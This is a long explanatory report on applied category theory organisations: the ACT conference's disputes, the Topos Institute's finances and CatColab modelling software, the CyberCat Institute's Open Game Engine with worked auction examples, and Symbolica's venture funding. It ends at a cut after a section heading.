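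Gavranović complained on the forum that the fee was close to that of the largest deep learning conferences. Sobocinski replied that he knew of no cheaper conference that offered five days with catering, invited speakers and a dinner. Others pointed out that such fees are normal in theoretical computer science. The complaint still matters because the field depends on newcomers. An organiser recalled on Category Theory Zulip that some people who attended the 2024 meeting in Oxford had no employer to reimburse them, and some came without registering.

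Few people volunteer to host. In the same discussion, a steering committee member said the conference could not settle on a fixed time of year until more applied category theorists held senior posts and more than one of them offered to host each time.

### A meeting place and its limits

The research organisations choose their own staff and subjects, but at the conference outside reviewers assess work from all of them, so a young researcher can earn a publication that an employer can't award. The conference is also one of the few places where the whole field meets. In March 2026 Baez wrote that the Topos Institute, its UK branch and the Safeguarded AI project were three of the main employers of applied category theorists, and that very few of their people still posted on the forum. He knew of no public forum that would reach most of the conference's attendees.

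Regular contact has helped spread a common vocabulary. Joe Moeller and Aaron Ames, who work on control theory, had two entries on the 2026 list. Both are about Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. One builds on the lens-based systems theory that Myers helped develop, and the other defines controllers through a structure closely related to lenses. Myers and Capucci also worked on Lyapunov functions for the same meeting, so the two pairs can compare their results almost directly.

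The vocabulary has spread much less outside the field. Baez described an ideal paper as one that helps to solve a problem and does not merely translate it into category theory (Category Theory Zulip, 2025). The 2026 list includes work on DNA, public health data, building codes, vote counting and materials modelled on pinecones, but most entries are mathematics, logic or quantum theory. Daniel Romero Schellhorn, whose entry applies category theory to AI systems that combine neural networks with logic, wrote that the divide between the two communities is deep and that even researchers in his own part of AI had yet to acknowledge category theory. The 2026 programme committee was also mostly academic, with 42 of its 49 members working at universities or academies, not counting the two chairs and the separate teaching group.

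Mathematicians and computer scientists also disagree about what the proceedings are for. A conference paper can make a career in computer science, but mathematicians generally don't take such papers seriously. For several years the two sides argued over whether the proceedings should appear in *Compositionality*, the field's own journal. Some of its editors feared that short papers with quick reviews would lower its standards, and the proceedings went to EPTCS instead. Under a compromise planned for 2026, accepted papers would appear in EPTCS and the chairs would invite some of the best authors to submit longer versions to *Compositionality*.

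The new teaching track caused a sharper dispute. Several committee members learned from the public announcement that papers on teaching would be published separately and reviewed by two or three other people. They wrote an open letter, and one of them, Mario Román, invited colleagues to consider leaving the committee for the year. The steering committee kept the track but moved its papers into a companion volume. It also promised a written rule that the programme committee must be consulted before anyone creates another such track. Sobocinski wanted talks on teaching but saw no need for a published volume. He warned that the conference had not yet established a reputation for quality, and that this could hurt younger researchers who need a strong publication record.

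AI-written submissions have made the reviewers' job harder. The 2025 chairs noticed only one obvious case among 50 submissions. In 2026 Hedges expected about half the papers assigned to him to be fake and reviewed with suspicion for the first time, though the reality was less bad than he had feared. In June, after the committee announced its decisions, several authors complained publicly about the quality of at least one accepted paper, and one said he was certain that a language model had written it. Capucci, who was on the committee, blamed a series of slips that left one submission without enough attention. He thought it should now be rejected because it made no sense to anyone, regardless of whether an AI had written it. The steering committee began to look into the matter but had not yet agreed on an AI policy.

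## The Topos Institute in Berkeley and Oxford

The Topos Institute is one of the main employers of the mathematicians who meet at these conferences. Its staff research categorical systems theory and write software for people who model systems of interacting parts.

### Founders and purpose

David Spivak and Brendan Fong incorporated the Topos Institute in October 2019 after ten months of planning, according to its *Spring 2021 Report* (2021). Spivak had been a research scientist at MIT and had founded Conexus AI, a data integration company. Fong had a doctorate from Oxford and had worked at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. They had co-written *Backprop as Functor*, the 2017 paper on learners. Fong became chief executive, and Spivak joined the first board with Ilyas Khan and Edward Kmett. Khan, the chairman, ran the company Cambridge Quantum Computing. Kmett was a researcher at the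 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.

The founders wanted to shape technology for public benefit by advancing the "sciences of integration and connection". In *Welcome to the Topos Blog*, Fong (2021) described a world dominated by large systems, such as supply chains, the internet and the climate, and wanted new mathematics to serve the people living in it. The institute promised to do its research openly so that others could use it.

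That plan would have fitted awkwardly into a university department or a company. A department hires people to teach and publish, but the institute's small staff also wrote software, ran a weekly public seminar, edited open-access journals and helped run the nLab, a research wiki with more than 14,000 pages. A company usually has to protect what it sells, and Spivak already had a company. As a nonprofit, the institute could accept both donations and research contracts.

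The Topos Institute had no university budget to draw on. It paid no salaries in its first tax year, which ended in September 2020, and in spring 2021 it was still trying to raise $240,000 to cover that year's plans.

### Staff and the two offices

The institute began with its two founders and four other researchers: the logician Valeria de Paiva, the data scientist Evan Patterson, the mathematician Tim Hosgood and Toby Smithe, whose *Cyber Kittens* paper was an early attempt at categorical cybernetics. It employed 19 people over the course of 2023, according to its *FY24 Form 990*, a US tax return. In the year to September 2024, Fong earned $131,275, Spivak $126,308 and Patterson $124,359, according to ProPublica's *Topos Institute*, which collects the institute's tax filings.

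The institute had a small Oxford office from its first year, but set up a British company only when it began to expand there. Companies House's *Company Overview for TOPOS RESEARCH UK* dates incorporation to 8 July 2024 and gives an address in Beaumont Street, Oxford. The institute advertised for postdocs in the city seven weeks later, and for a director of UK operations in October 2025.

The Topos Institute's *Legal information* page describes the two bodies as legally independent, but the American accounts treat the British one as a wholly owned subsidiary. The British company has no shares, so nobody owns it in the ordinary sense. The two bodies share a mission and publish joint accounts, and Fong is both chief executive and a trustee of the UK body, according to the Topos Institute's *Brendan Fong*.

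Both offices were hiring in late 2026. The Topos Institute blog lists calls from October and November for a postdoc and research software engineers in Oxford, and for a type theorist and a postdoc on "compositional specs" in Berkeley. An earlier set of vacancies on the institute's website included an Oxford post in ecological modelling. The lease on the Berkeley office ends at the end of December 2026.

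### Income and spending

The institute's income has grown about tenfold since its first tax year. The figures below are in thousands of dollars, for years ending in September. The 2020 to 2022 figures come from the tax filings, which combine government and private grants. Later figures come from the Topos Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, which include the Oxford company.

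| Year | Total income | Government | Private | US federal share | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 256 | not separate | not separate | not separate | 89 |
| 2021 | 938 | not separate | not separate | not separate | 672 |
| 2022 | 1,449 | not separate | not separate | not separate | 1,132 |
| 2023 | 1,974 | 871 | 1,077 | 44% | 1,701 |
| 2024 | 1,831 | 980 | 795 | 53% | 1,902 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 1,765 | 916 | 34% | 2,456 |

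According to the 2021 report, the institute had raised $1.6 million by that spring: $947,260 from grants and contracts, $608,574 from foundations, $47,300 from companies and $19,630 from individuals. The tax filings for 2020 and 2021 add up to only $1.19 million, so the larger sum probably includes money that funders had promised for later years.

Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes made up about 71 percent of spending in 2025. Management and general costs made up 35 percent, compared with the 22 percent the institute had planned to spend on administration in 2021. Legal bills rose from $18,739 in 2024 to $81,546 in 2025, as the Oxford company was starting up.

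#### Defence money

The American military has been the institute's largest identifiable funder. The Topos Institute's *Single Audit Reports* for the year to September 2024 show that it spent $978,619 of federal grant money, all of it from the Department of Defense. Four Air Force awards account for $619,316, and the other $359,303 came through the University of Florida. This money made up 53 percent of the institute's income that year and nearly all its government funding.

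In 2021 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research was already paying for Spivak's research programme on "connected intelligence", which aimed to find mathematics for modelling and controlling intelligence that arises from many interacting parts. The awards in the 2024 audit ran from September 2020 to September 2026. The 2025 accounts do not break federal money down by department, but 34 percent of that year's income is about $924,000, close to the 2024 figure.

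The auditors found a weakness in how the institute charged costs to these awards. They questioned $3,494, including costs the rules don't allow. The institute accepted the finding, retrained staff and added more frequent reviews.

#### Donors concerned with AI risk

Three of the four foundation donors the institute named in 2021 were known for their concern about AI risk. They were Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long Term Future Fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fourth was Khan's own foundation. The institute did not publish separate amounts, so the $608,574 from foundations is roughly the most the three could have given by then.

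In a later round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give the institute $213,000. This doesn't prove that the institute received the money, since the fund cautioned in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) that some grants might not happen if they proved too hard to arrange.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also paid for *Finding the Right Abstractions*, an online summit in May 2021 at which the institute wanted computer scientists and AI experts to work on new foundations for AI safety. The FTX Foundation awarded $30,000 through its Future Fund for a January 2023 follow-up retreat. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, collapsed in November 2022. Within days the institute announced in its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) that it was declining the grant and would return the money in full. Its accounts still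 listed a $30,000 grant refund as owed in September 2023, and it paid that sum during the following year.

Other private support was less closely tied to AI. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists $50,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. *Advancing the future of the internet by making math more inclusive* describes Mozilla's support for AlgebraicJulia, the institute's software for scientific models.

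#### The UK share

Baez (August 2025) wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that ARIA largely funded the institute's UK branch through its Safeguarded AI programme. The accounts for the year to September 2025, the first with income in Oxford, support this. The Oxford company received $582,279 in government grants and $171,464 in private money, of which $96,125 was a transfer from Berkeley. Government grants therefore made up about 88 percent of its funding from outside the institute.

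That $582,279 was 21 percent of the whole institute's income, but the true UK share was probably higher. Government income at both sites came to about $1.77 million, including about $924,000 from US federal agencies. Other governments must have provided the remaining $841,000 or so, which was 31 percent of all income. Berkeley received part of that money, and some of Berkeley's part was certainly British, because UK agencies owed the institute about $192,000 at the end of the year, while all the Oxford company's funders together owed it only $99,254. If ARIA was the source of all the British government money, its programme provided between 21 and 31 percent of the institute's income.

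British money therefore made the institute less dependent on the Pentagon, but not less dependent on governments overall, which provided 65 percent of its income in 2025, up from 54 percent the year before. The institute also had $2.36 million in conditional grants and contracts for the next two years, compared with $0.72 million a year earlier. It can collect that money only as it does the work. Its net assets of $1.22 million would have covered about six months of spending.

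### CatColab, from drawing to result

The institute's most visible product is CatColab, software that lets people build formal models collaboratively. The institute announced it in October 2024 and released version 0.6 in June 2026. In talk abstracts for a workshop of the homalg project, a collaboration on software for algebra, Patterson and Matt Cuffaro describe how CatColab works. Patterson says people should be able to use it without knowing any category theory.

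A CatColab user first picks a modelling language, which the developers call a theory. It fixes the kinds of things that can appear in a model and the ways they can connect. The user draws a model in that language, then picks an analysis, which Cuffaro defines as something one can do with a model. Because the model is separate from the analysis, the drawing contains no hidden assumptions about how to simulate it, and the user can run several analyses on it.

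Suppose someone wants to model an epidemic with a causal loop diagram, a standard tool for sketching feedback. This language has variables and links between them. A plus link means that a rise in the first variable pushes the second one up, and a minus link means that it pushes the second one down. The user draws three variables and four links:

- infected people → new infections (plus)
- new infections → infected people (plus)
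- new infections → susceptible people (minus)
- susceptible people → new infections (plus)

In CatColab this drawing is also a category. The variables are its objects, the links are maps, and two links in a row compose into a longer map whose sign is the product of their signs. The loop from new infections to infected people and back is plus times plus, which is plus, so more infections lead to still more. The loop from new infections to susceptible people and back is minus times plus, which is minus. It slows growth because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

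The category makes such loops easy to find. To search for loops that work against growth, one can use a very small pattern, a single variable with one minus link back to itself. No link in the drawing starts and ends at the same variable, so none matches. But the category also contains the composed maps, including the two-link loop through susceptible people, which has a minus sign and therefore matches. The same pattern matches loops of any length. Patterson contrasts this with searches that treat a model only as a set of dots and arrows.

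The diagram shows that two loops compete, but it has no numbers and so can't show which one wins, or when. For that the user can draw the epidemic again in another language, the Petri net. A Petri net has stocks of things and events that use some of them up and produce others. Infection uses up one susceptible and one infected person and produces two infected people. Recovery uses up one infected person and produces one recovered person. Under the usual rule, called mass action, each event happens at a rate proportional to the product of the amounts it uses up. With S susceptible, I infected and R recovered people, this gives three equations:

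- S changes at the rate −b·S·I
- I changes at the rate b·S·I − c·I
- R changes at the rate c·I

CatColab compiles a drawing into a form that a simulator can run, so the user only has to supply the numbers. With 990 susceptible and 10 infected people, b = 0.0005 and c = 0.1 per day, there are 0.0005 × 990 × 10 = 4.95 new infections and 0.1 × 10 = 1 recovery on the first day, so the number of infected people is rising by 3.95 a day. It keeps rising until 0.0005·S falls to 0.1, when 200 susceptible people are left. At that point about 480 of the 1,000 people are infected, and from then on the loop that works against growth is stronger.

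Anyone who knows epidemiology could write these equations without CatColab, and older simulation packages also solve them. CatColab's possible advantages are that the drawing is the model, that different modelling languages share one set of tools, and that users can join small models into a large one. Patterson's team makes the tools general by having developers define each language in a single "meta-logic". The simple interface helps less as simulations become more specialised. Cuffaro gives the example of simulations that combine several kinds of physics, where setting the boundary conditions can require custom code from an experienced programmer. He is working on more flexible interfaces for such cases.

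There is little evidence of outside use of CatColab. In Bristol in August 2025, the institute showed about 50 category theorists and software engineers from Safeguarded AI how to build models in it. The workshop where Patterson and Cuffaro presented it was also for specialists in categories and computing. These audiences can judge how well the software is designed, but demonstrations to them are not evidence that an ecologist or a health department would choose it over existing tools. The institute seems to be looking for such users. Its vacancies in 2026 included the ecological modelling job and one for "problem-driven software development", and in November it published a post on turning food chains into equations.

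### How much of the work is cybernetics

Very little of the institute's current work is categorical cybernetics proper. Of the 22 entries on its blog between January and 25 November 2026, seven are job calls, notices about the summer programme or a link to a press article. Judging by their titles, the other 15 divide as follows:

| Subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Modelling and CatColab | 8 |
| Pure category theory, logic and type theory | 5 |
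| Dynamical systems | 1 |
| General essay on computation | 1 |

No blog post title from 2026 mentions games, learners, controllers or lenses. In 2021 and 2022 the blog had posts on lenses, on a category for strategic games and on deep neural networks as nested dynamical systems. The blog is only a rough guide to the institute's work, but the tax return for the year to September 2024 gives a similar picture, listing polynomial functors, categorical systems theory and collaborative modelling tools as research highlights. The institute spent $1.11 million on research that year, and its staff produced more than 17 articles.

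Polynomial functors, which Spivak has promoted for years, are the closest of these subjects to cybernetics. They allow an interface to change with the state of the system. For example, a locked door accepts one action, turning the key, while an unlocked door also accepts pushing. The polynomial for this door is y + y², with one term for each state and the number of available actions as the exponent. A map between two such interfaces carries states forward and actions back, as a lens does, but the actions that can come back depend on the state. An ordinary lens is the special case in which every state accepts the same kind of feedback. The institute could use polynomial functors to describe players and learners, but it mostly uses its mathematics for other things.

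### Whether the mathematics does any good

In March 2026 *Quanta Magazine* ran an article about this kind of mathematics under the headline "Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?", and the institute listed it on its blog. In its 2021 report, the institute had claimed that its research would make models and programming languages precise and controllable enough to help protect society, and even "humanity's continued existence", from errors in connected computer systems. Five years later it had produced a good deal of mathematics, a free textbook, a YouTube channel with more than 12,500 subscribers and modelling software that had not yet reached version 1.0. None of this shows that the mathematics has made any large system safer, but the plan was always long-term, and a staff of about 20 could not be expected to transform the world's computing infrastructure in that time.

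John Baez has a different worry, that abstract mathematics may have bad uses. Fong is his former student and he was an early adviser to the institute, but he has decided to stay out of Safeguarded AI, which he is watching with "profoundly mixed emotions". He developed a way of joining open systems together, which his team uses to model epidemics, but he cannot control how others use it. The same mathematics helped to inspire Libkind and Myers's double operadic theory of systems, which now looks likely to play a large part in ARIA's AI programme.

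Baez accepts that category theorists do less harm by working on safeguards than by making AI more powerful. But he thinks they could also leave AI alone and work on other subjects, such as epidemiology or measures of biodiversity. He also considers retreating into safe and beautiful subjects such as the mathematics of music, but feels that doing only that would be shirking his responsibility.

Capucci, who works on the programme, replied that his colleagues were doing a new kind of control theory. His example was balancing an electricity grid, which human experts still do largely by hand and which matters for the move to clean energy. He conceded that nobody working at this level of abstraction can rule out harmful uses. In his view, withdrawing would waste the privileges and resources society has given mathematicians, so they should present their work in ways that encourage good uses and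 also be politically active.

Both men assume that the mathematics will be powerful enough to matter, but the evidence for that is still weak. Capucci's grid is an example of what the tools might do, and the epidemic modelling that Baez mentions is the closest to an established use. The Pentagon and ARIA both fund research long before it has any users, so their grants show that experts found the ideas promising, but not that the tools are useful. A better test would be whether an outside team can build a model in CatColab, rely on it for a real decision and explain what they would have missed with ordinary software.

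## The CyberCat Institute and its spin-off companies

Members of the CyberCat Institute believe that for-profit companies are the best way to show that an idea has economic value. They have proposed testing whether categorical cybernetics is useful by turning its ideas into products and seeing who pays for them. The Topos Institute, by contrast, relies mainly on government grants.

### From a network to a nonprofit

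The CyberCat Institute dates its beginning to 2022, when a group of researchers formed an informal network. Their first product was the Open Game Engine, a program for analysing games built from components. In 2023 they turned it into a company, 20squares. Money from 20squares helped start a nonprofit, the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, which they incorporated in 2024.

The company funded the CyberCat Institute, whereas a grant-funded research body usually exists before its companies. But public money had already paid for much of the theory, through the Oxford project on open games and the studentships at Strathclyde.

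The network needed a nonprofit because an informal group can't apply for research grants or sign contracts. The institute does both, particularly for open source software, and coordinates joint projects among the members. It also acts as an incubator, supporting technologies until they can become businesses, and describes itself as "neither academic nor startup". Members still exchange ideas mostly through the network, which they call an "invisible college", and the institute is meant to support the network rather than replace it.

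Each spin-off is a separate legal entity. The institute says it chose its set-up to avoid the common pitfalls of turning university research into products and to keep administration light. It doesn't list the pitfalls, but founders often complain that universities demand a large shareholding and take months to negotiate it. A separate company can sell shares to investors, which a nonprofit can't do, and if it fails, its debts stay with it. But the institute has no automatic claim on a successful company's profits. It hasn't published the size of the contribution from 20squares or any agreement about future payments.

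### The Open Game Engine

Users of the Open Game Engine describe a game in a small language built into Haskell, a general programming language. The software is open source under the AGPL licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *philipp-zahn / open-games-engine*, a catalogue entry for the economist Philipp Zahn's copy of the code. Anyone may use and change the software, but those who offer a changed version to others, even as an online service, must publish their changes. A company built on such software therefore probably earns its money from its skill in building and interpreting models.

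The CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) explains how the engine works. Each component has a *play* function, which turns a strategy into a lens, and an *evaluate* function, which assesses the strategy against the player's observation and the rest of the game.

The engine returns more detail than the on-paper result, which is only whether the strategies are in equilibrium. For each decision, it lists the player's move and its payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and which facts the player could and could not observe. An analyst can therefore see who would change their strategy and how much they would gain.

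### Checking a sealed-bid auction

Suppose Anna and Ben bid for a painting that is worth 10 to Anna and 6 to Ben, and both know both values. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's bid. The higher bidder wins and pays that bid, and a coin toss settles a tie.

In the engine, each bidder is a component that observes nothing, sends out a bid and gets back a payoff. The auction is a third component, with no player in it. It takes in both bids, picks the winner, and returns the value of the painting minus the price to the winner and 0 to the loser. The analyst places the two bidders side by side and connects both to the auction.

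The engine needs a proposed strategy for each player. Suppose each bidder offers exactly what the painting is worth to them, so Anna bids 10 and Ben bids 6. Anna wins and pays 10, and both get a payoff of 0.

*Symbolic Open Games*, a design document for the engine, sets out what happens next. The program holds every other strategy fixed, tries each possible move for one player, plays out the rest of the game and compares the payoffs. With Ben's bid fixed at 6, it finds these payoffs for Anna:

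- 0 for any bid from 0 to 5, because she loses;
- 2 on average for a bid of 6, because she has half a chance of gaining 4;
- 3 for a bid of 7, 2 for 8, 1 for 9 and 0 for 10.

The record shows that Anna bid 10 and earned 0, when her best bid, 7, would have earned 3. The engine then fixes her bid at 10 and tries every bid Ben could make. He gets 0 from any bid up to 9. A bid of 10 would give him a 50% chance of paying 10 for something worth 6 to him, an average loss of 2. Ben can't do better, but Anna can, so the proposal is not an equilibrium.

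| Anna's bid | Ben's bid | Payoffs (Anna, Ben) | Who gains by changing | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0, 0 | Anna, by bidding 7 | No |
| 7 | 6 | 3, 0 | Nobody | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | 5, 0 | Ben, by bidding 5 | No |
| 9 | 8 | 1, 0 | Nobody | Yes |

Building the auction from components makes it easy to change the rules. To make the winner pay the loser's bid, as in a second-price auction, the analyst rewrites only the auction component. The original proposal, 10 for Anna and 6 for Ben, now passes. Anna pays 6 and earns 4, and no other bid would earn her more. Ben still has no better bid, because he would have to match Anna's 10 to have a chance of winning, and would then pay 10.

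### What the check can and cannot establish

For a game with a fixed list of moves, the engine tries every alternative, so if it finds no gain, no player in that model can gain by changing strategy alone. If a player can gain, the engine shows which one and by how much, which is useful to anyone designing an auction or a market.

The engine only checks proposals, so to find every equilibrium of the first auction, an analyst has to run it on all 121 pairs of bids. Four pairs pass. In each, Anna bids 6, 7, 8 or 9 and Ben bids one less. The program doesn't predict which of the four the bidders would reach, which matters to the seller because the price ranges from 6 to 9. With ten bidders, checking one proposal requires trying only 100 alternative bids, but there are about 26 billion proposals to check.

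The answer also depends on which moves are listed. With whole-number bids, Anna can't improve on 7 against Ben's 6. If she could bid 6.5, she would earn 3.5 instead of 3, and the bids of 7 and 6 would no longer be an equilibrium. *Symbolic Open Games* considers connecting the engine to SMT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. A solver could in principle search for a profitable bid without trying each one.

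The engine changes one player's move at a time, so two players who change together are a harder problem. At bids of 7 and 6, Anna earns 3 and Ben earns 0. If Anna paid Ben 4 to bid 0, she could win with a bid of 1 and keep 5 after paying him. Both would be better off, and the seller would get 1 instead of 7. The check passes the bids of 7 and 6 without warning about this deal.

Some equilibria are also hard to believe. In the second-price auction, Ben could bid 10 and Anna 0. Ben wins and pays nothing, and Anna can't gain by outbidding him, because she would pay 10 for a painting worth 10 to her. These bids pass the check, but few people would expect Anna to give up a painting that she values more than Ben does.

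Real bidders rarely know what an item is worth to their rivals, so the model has to include that uncertainty too. The engine does this with Bayesian open games, which the institute uses for most serious modelling. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to Anna, and she thinks it is equally likely to be worth 6 or 2 to Ben and expects him to bid that amount. Bidding 7 always wins and earns her 3. Bidding 3 wins only half the time but earns 7 when it does, for a better average of 3.5. If the chance that the painting is worth 6 to Ben is 60 percent, that average falls to 2.8 and she should bid 7. The engine does this arithmetic correctly for either probability, but the analyst has to supply an accurate one.

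### Blockchain contracts

Blockchains were an early market for this kind of analysis, because many of their financial rules already exist as computer code. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money automatically. If its rules reward unwanted behaviour, users can exploit them and the contract will still pay out.

In June 2022 the network published an analysis of a simplified version of staking on the Ethereum blockchain. In staking, owners lock up some of their currency and earn rewards for helping to confirm transactions. According to the CyberCat Institute's *Open Game Engine*, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, also gave a grant for using the engine on token auctions and other financial contracts. The researchers wanted to automate part of the work by connecting the engine to dapptools, a set of programs for developing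 and testing smart contracts.

Automation would matter because a person normally has to translate the contract into the engine's language, and a mistake in the translation means that the engine checks a different game from the one users will play. In formal verification, by contrast, a machine checks a proof that the program itself meets a specification. Both checks are useful for a contract that handles money, because it can meet its specification and still reward bad behaviour, and a programming error can defeat well-designed incentives.

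### From checking to learning

Writing down a good strategy to check is difficult for large games. Karachalias and van der Silk, who worked at the software company Tweag, addressed this by connecting the engine to RLlib, a Python library for reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning for Open Games*, 2022). The user still writes the game in Haskell, but a learning algorithm finds the strategies.

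The institute later adapted the engine so that each decision returns only its payoff instead of the long record. An optimiser then adjusts the strategy to raise the payoff, and the cycle repeats. The optimiser runs outside the framework of open games so that programmers can make it fast. A first attempt in 2019 reproduced a published model from environmental economics but put a heavy load on the CPU. No theory explained why the method worked until the founding paper of categorical cybernetics and the work on value iteration.

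An analyst can use a learner in two ways in the first-price auction. One is to fix Ben's bid at 6 and let Anna improve hers. A search over all her bids then ends at 7, wherever she starts. The other is to let both bidders learn, in which case the result depends on their starting bids. If Anna starts at 10 and Ben at 6, Anna drops to 7 and both stop. If Anna starts at 5 and Ben at 4, Ben raises his bid to 5, Anna responds with 6, and they stop there, so the seller gets 6 instead of 7. In bigger games, learners who keep reacting to one another may never settle. The institute acknowledges that there are few guarantees when several strategies change at once, but it finds that the method usually works well.

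### The airline

The institute's most ambitious use of learning was in pricing airline tickets. Airlines constantly change fares based on demand forecasts. According to the CyberCat Institute's *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (2025), most pricing systems still account for competitors only indirectly, through their effect on past sales. The institute wanted to model the competitor as a player who would respond.

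Airline markets suit a model made of components. Suppose one airline flies from Glasgow to London and from London to Rome, and a rival flies only from London to Rome. The two compete directly for passengers who start in London. But every seat on the Rome flight that the first airline sells to a passenger from Glasgow is one it can't sell in London, so its best fare in London depends on demand in Glasgow. A modeller can treat each flight as a component and use the connections between components to represent these effects.

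In early 2025 the institute wrote that its pricing engine had acquired an international airline as a client, its first large corporation. In May it described the work as a recently completed six-month research pilot. The airline was a client in that it took part in a project, but a pilot is much less than a system that sets fares every day. The institute has not named the airline. It expected its method to do better than traditional models on connecting flights, but neither of its two posts on the pilot gives a revenue figure or a comparison with the airline's existing system, so outsiders can't judge whether the engine would have earned the airline more money.

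Success could also be bad for passengers. The institute lists "avoiding markets from spiraling down" among the benefits of the approach, and its researchers have separately used the engine to investigate whether pricing algorithms can learn to collude. If two airlines both learn not to start a price war, fares stay high even without an agreement. The same software can help a regulator detect this or help an airline achieve it.

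### Profit and new companies

The institute says that 20squares is "fully operational, independent, and profitable". It gives no turnover, profit figure or client names, and doesn't say where the company is registered. Accounts for 20squares are hard to find in public records, so the claim rests on the institute's word. The claim is plausible, since a small firm that builds models for a few clients can cover its costs without much revenue. But a profit would show only that clients wanted the analysis, and they might have been equally happy with a good economist using ordinary methods.

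The institute also says that another technology from the network, a novel approach to quantum cryptography, received significant venture funding in 2024, but it names neither the company nor the investors. The company may be NeverLocal Ltd, which was incorporated on 25 September 2024, has a registered address in London and is listed as active (Companies House, *Company Overview for NEVERLOCAL LTD (15978286)*). One of its researchers published a paper on quantum cryptography in January 2026, *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Stambler, 2026), which designs a memory based on single quantum bits that is meant to be usable only once.

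The date and the subject fit, but the register entry shows no connection with CyberCat, so the match is only a guess. The company's first accounts were due by 25 June 2026 and should show roughly how much investors had put in. If NeverLocal is the right company, its work is also not closely related to categorical cybernetics, since Stambler's abstract relies on quantum states and standard cryptographic tools and doesn't mention lenses or games.

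The plan was to create at least one or two new companies a year. The network produced 20squares in 2023. By its own account, two more technologies crossed "into startup territory" in 2024, but one of them, the pricing engine, was still in a research pilot in 2025. The institute also said that it was incubating several kinds of machine learning and tools for mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to produce a desired outcome. None of the titles listed by category on the institute's blog announces a company based on this work. The network has one named company, one unnamed company with outside investors, and a product whose legal status is unclear. It came close to the target in the first two years, but there is no evidence that it met the target in 2025 or 2026.

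### The institute in 2026

When it set out this plan in early 2025, the institute expected to become a fully staffed organisation soon. It also wanted to hold regular meetups, conferences and summer schools, and to publish scientific and popular periodicals. Its description of itself and its list of projects give no figures for staff or income. The institute says it is based in the European Union but does not name a country, which makes its accounts harder to trace than those of the Topos Institute.

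The blog, a rough measure of activity, published 28 posts between April 2024 and the middle of May 2025. Judging by the order of posts on the website of the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, only three more had appeared by August 2026. One was the June 2025 article on the engine, which is also the latest post in the blog's "game theory" category. Another was about dependent optics, a topic in pure theory. Fewer posts don't mean that research has stopped. Hedges and two colleagues demonstrated their compiler for programs built from lenses at the 2026 conference in Tallinn. The blog had earlier carried a series on designing a language for such programs, with a syntax meant to resemble that of the Open Game Engine.

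The list of projects also looks out of date. In July 2026 it still had four entries: the engine, the analysis of smart contracts, the study of collusion, and the foundations of categorical cybernetics. It described the people working on the foundations as based mainly at Strathclyde, although most had left by the end of 2025. It didn't mention the airline project or quantum cryptography.

The only event listed on the blog, a workshop in Edinburgh called Mathematics for Governance Design, took place before the institute announced its plans for regular events. About half of the participants were social scientists and half were category theorists, an unusual mix for a field whose meetings mostly attract mathematicians and computer scientists. There is no sign of the planned periodicals.

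## Symbolica and venture money for category theory

The CyberCat Institute's first company grew out of software that already worked. Symbolica began with investors' money and a plan to replace the design behind most of today's AI models. By April 2024 it had raised $33 million, more than three times the Topos Institute's total income over its first six tax years. Two years later its main product was software for building AI agents, which runs on other companies' models. (The company did not make the computer algebra program of the same name.)

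### From Tesla to category theory

George Morgan spent four years at Tesla, where he started as an intern and became a senior engineer on Autopilot, the driver-assistance system. *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Morgan thought Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, relied too much on bigger models, more data and more computing power. He wanted models that could process information according to rules. In 2022 he left and founded Symbolica.

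Goldman writes that the investor Vinod Khosla gave Morgan $2 million in 2023 to prove that category theory could make AI models reason. But the company's research leads, Bruno Gavranović and Paul Lessard, wrote in a comment on *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (Baez, 2024) that the money was for a different approach to symbolic reasoning, hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join any number of points, and rewriting replaces pieces of it according to fixed rules. This approach turned out not to be viable, and the company switched to category theory around November 2023, when Gavranović had just finished his doctoral thesis at Strathclyde.

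The researchers' version is more convincing, because they worked there and had little reason to invent a failed first plan. By their account, the company had worked on category theory for only about five months before the big investment in April 2024. Gavranović and Lessard say that, besides category theory, investors were impressed by a text model the engineering team had built independently. Unlike most language models, it did not produce its output one piece at a time.

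VentureBeat reported that Symbolica had raised $33 million in total, which matches the researchers' account of $2 million in seed money followed by a $31 million round. Goldman called the whole $33 million a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large round, while BTW Media, a trade site, reported a Series A of £24.5 million, or about $31 million. Khosla Ventures led the investment, and Day One Ventures, General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures joined it. The investors did not disclose their valuation of the company.

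Khosla told Goldman that he did not understand the mathematics, but reasoned that an idea must be important if very smart people gravitate to it. He also guessed that he had invested in 40 to 50 AI companies since 2012, and said that his willingness to fail allowed him to succeed. His investment shows that he thought the idea had a reasonable chance, but it is weak evidence about whether the mathematics works.

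Symbolica had 16 staff at the time. Morgan told Goldman that the company would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer", the network design behind the language models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He told VentureBeat that the new models would be smaller, need less training data and let people see what the models had learned. BTW Media reported that the first product would be a coding assistant, due in early 2025.

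Baez wrote that some category theorists worried about the launch because they were afraid of hype, while he worried more about what would happen if the technology worked. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in *Any thoughts on Symbolica?* asked whether the company might make AI more capable without making it correspondingly easier to understand and verify.

### A network as a structure-preserving map

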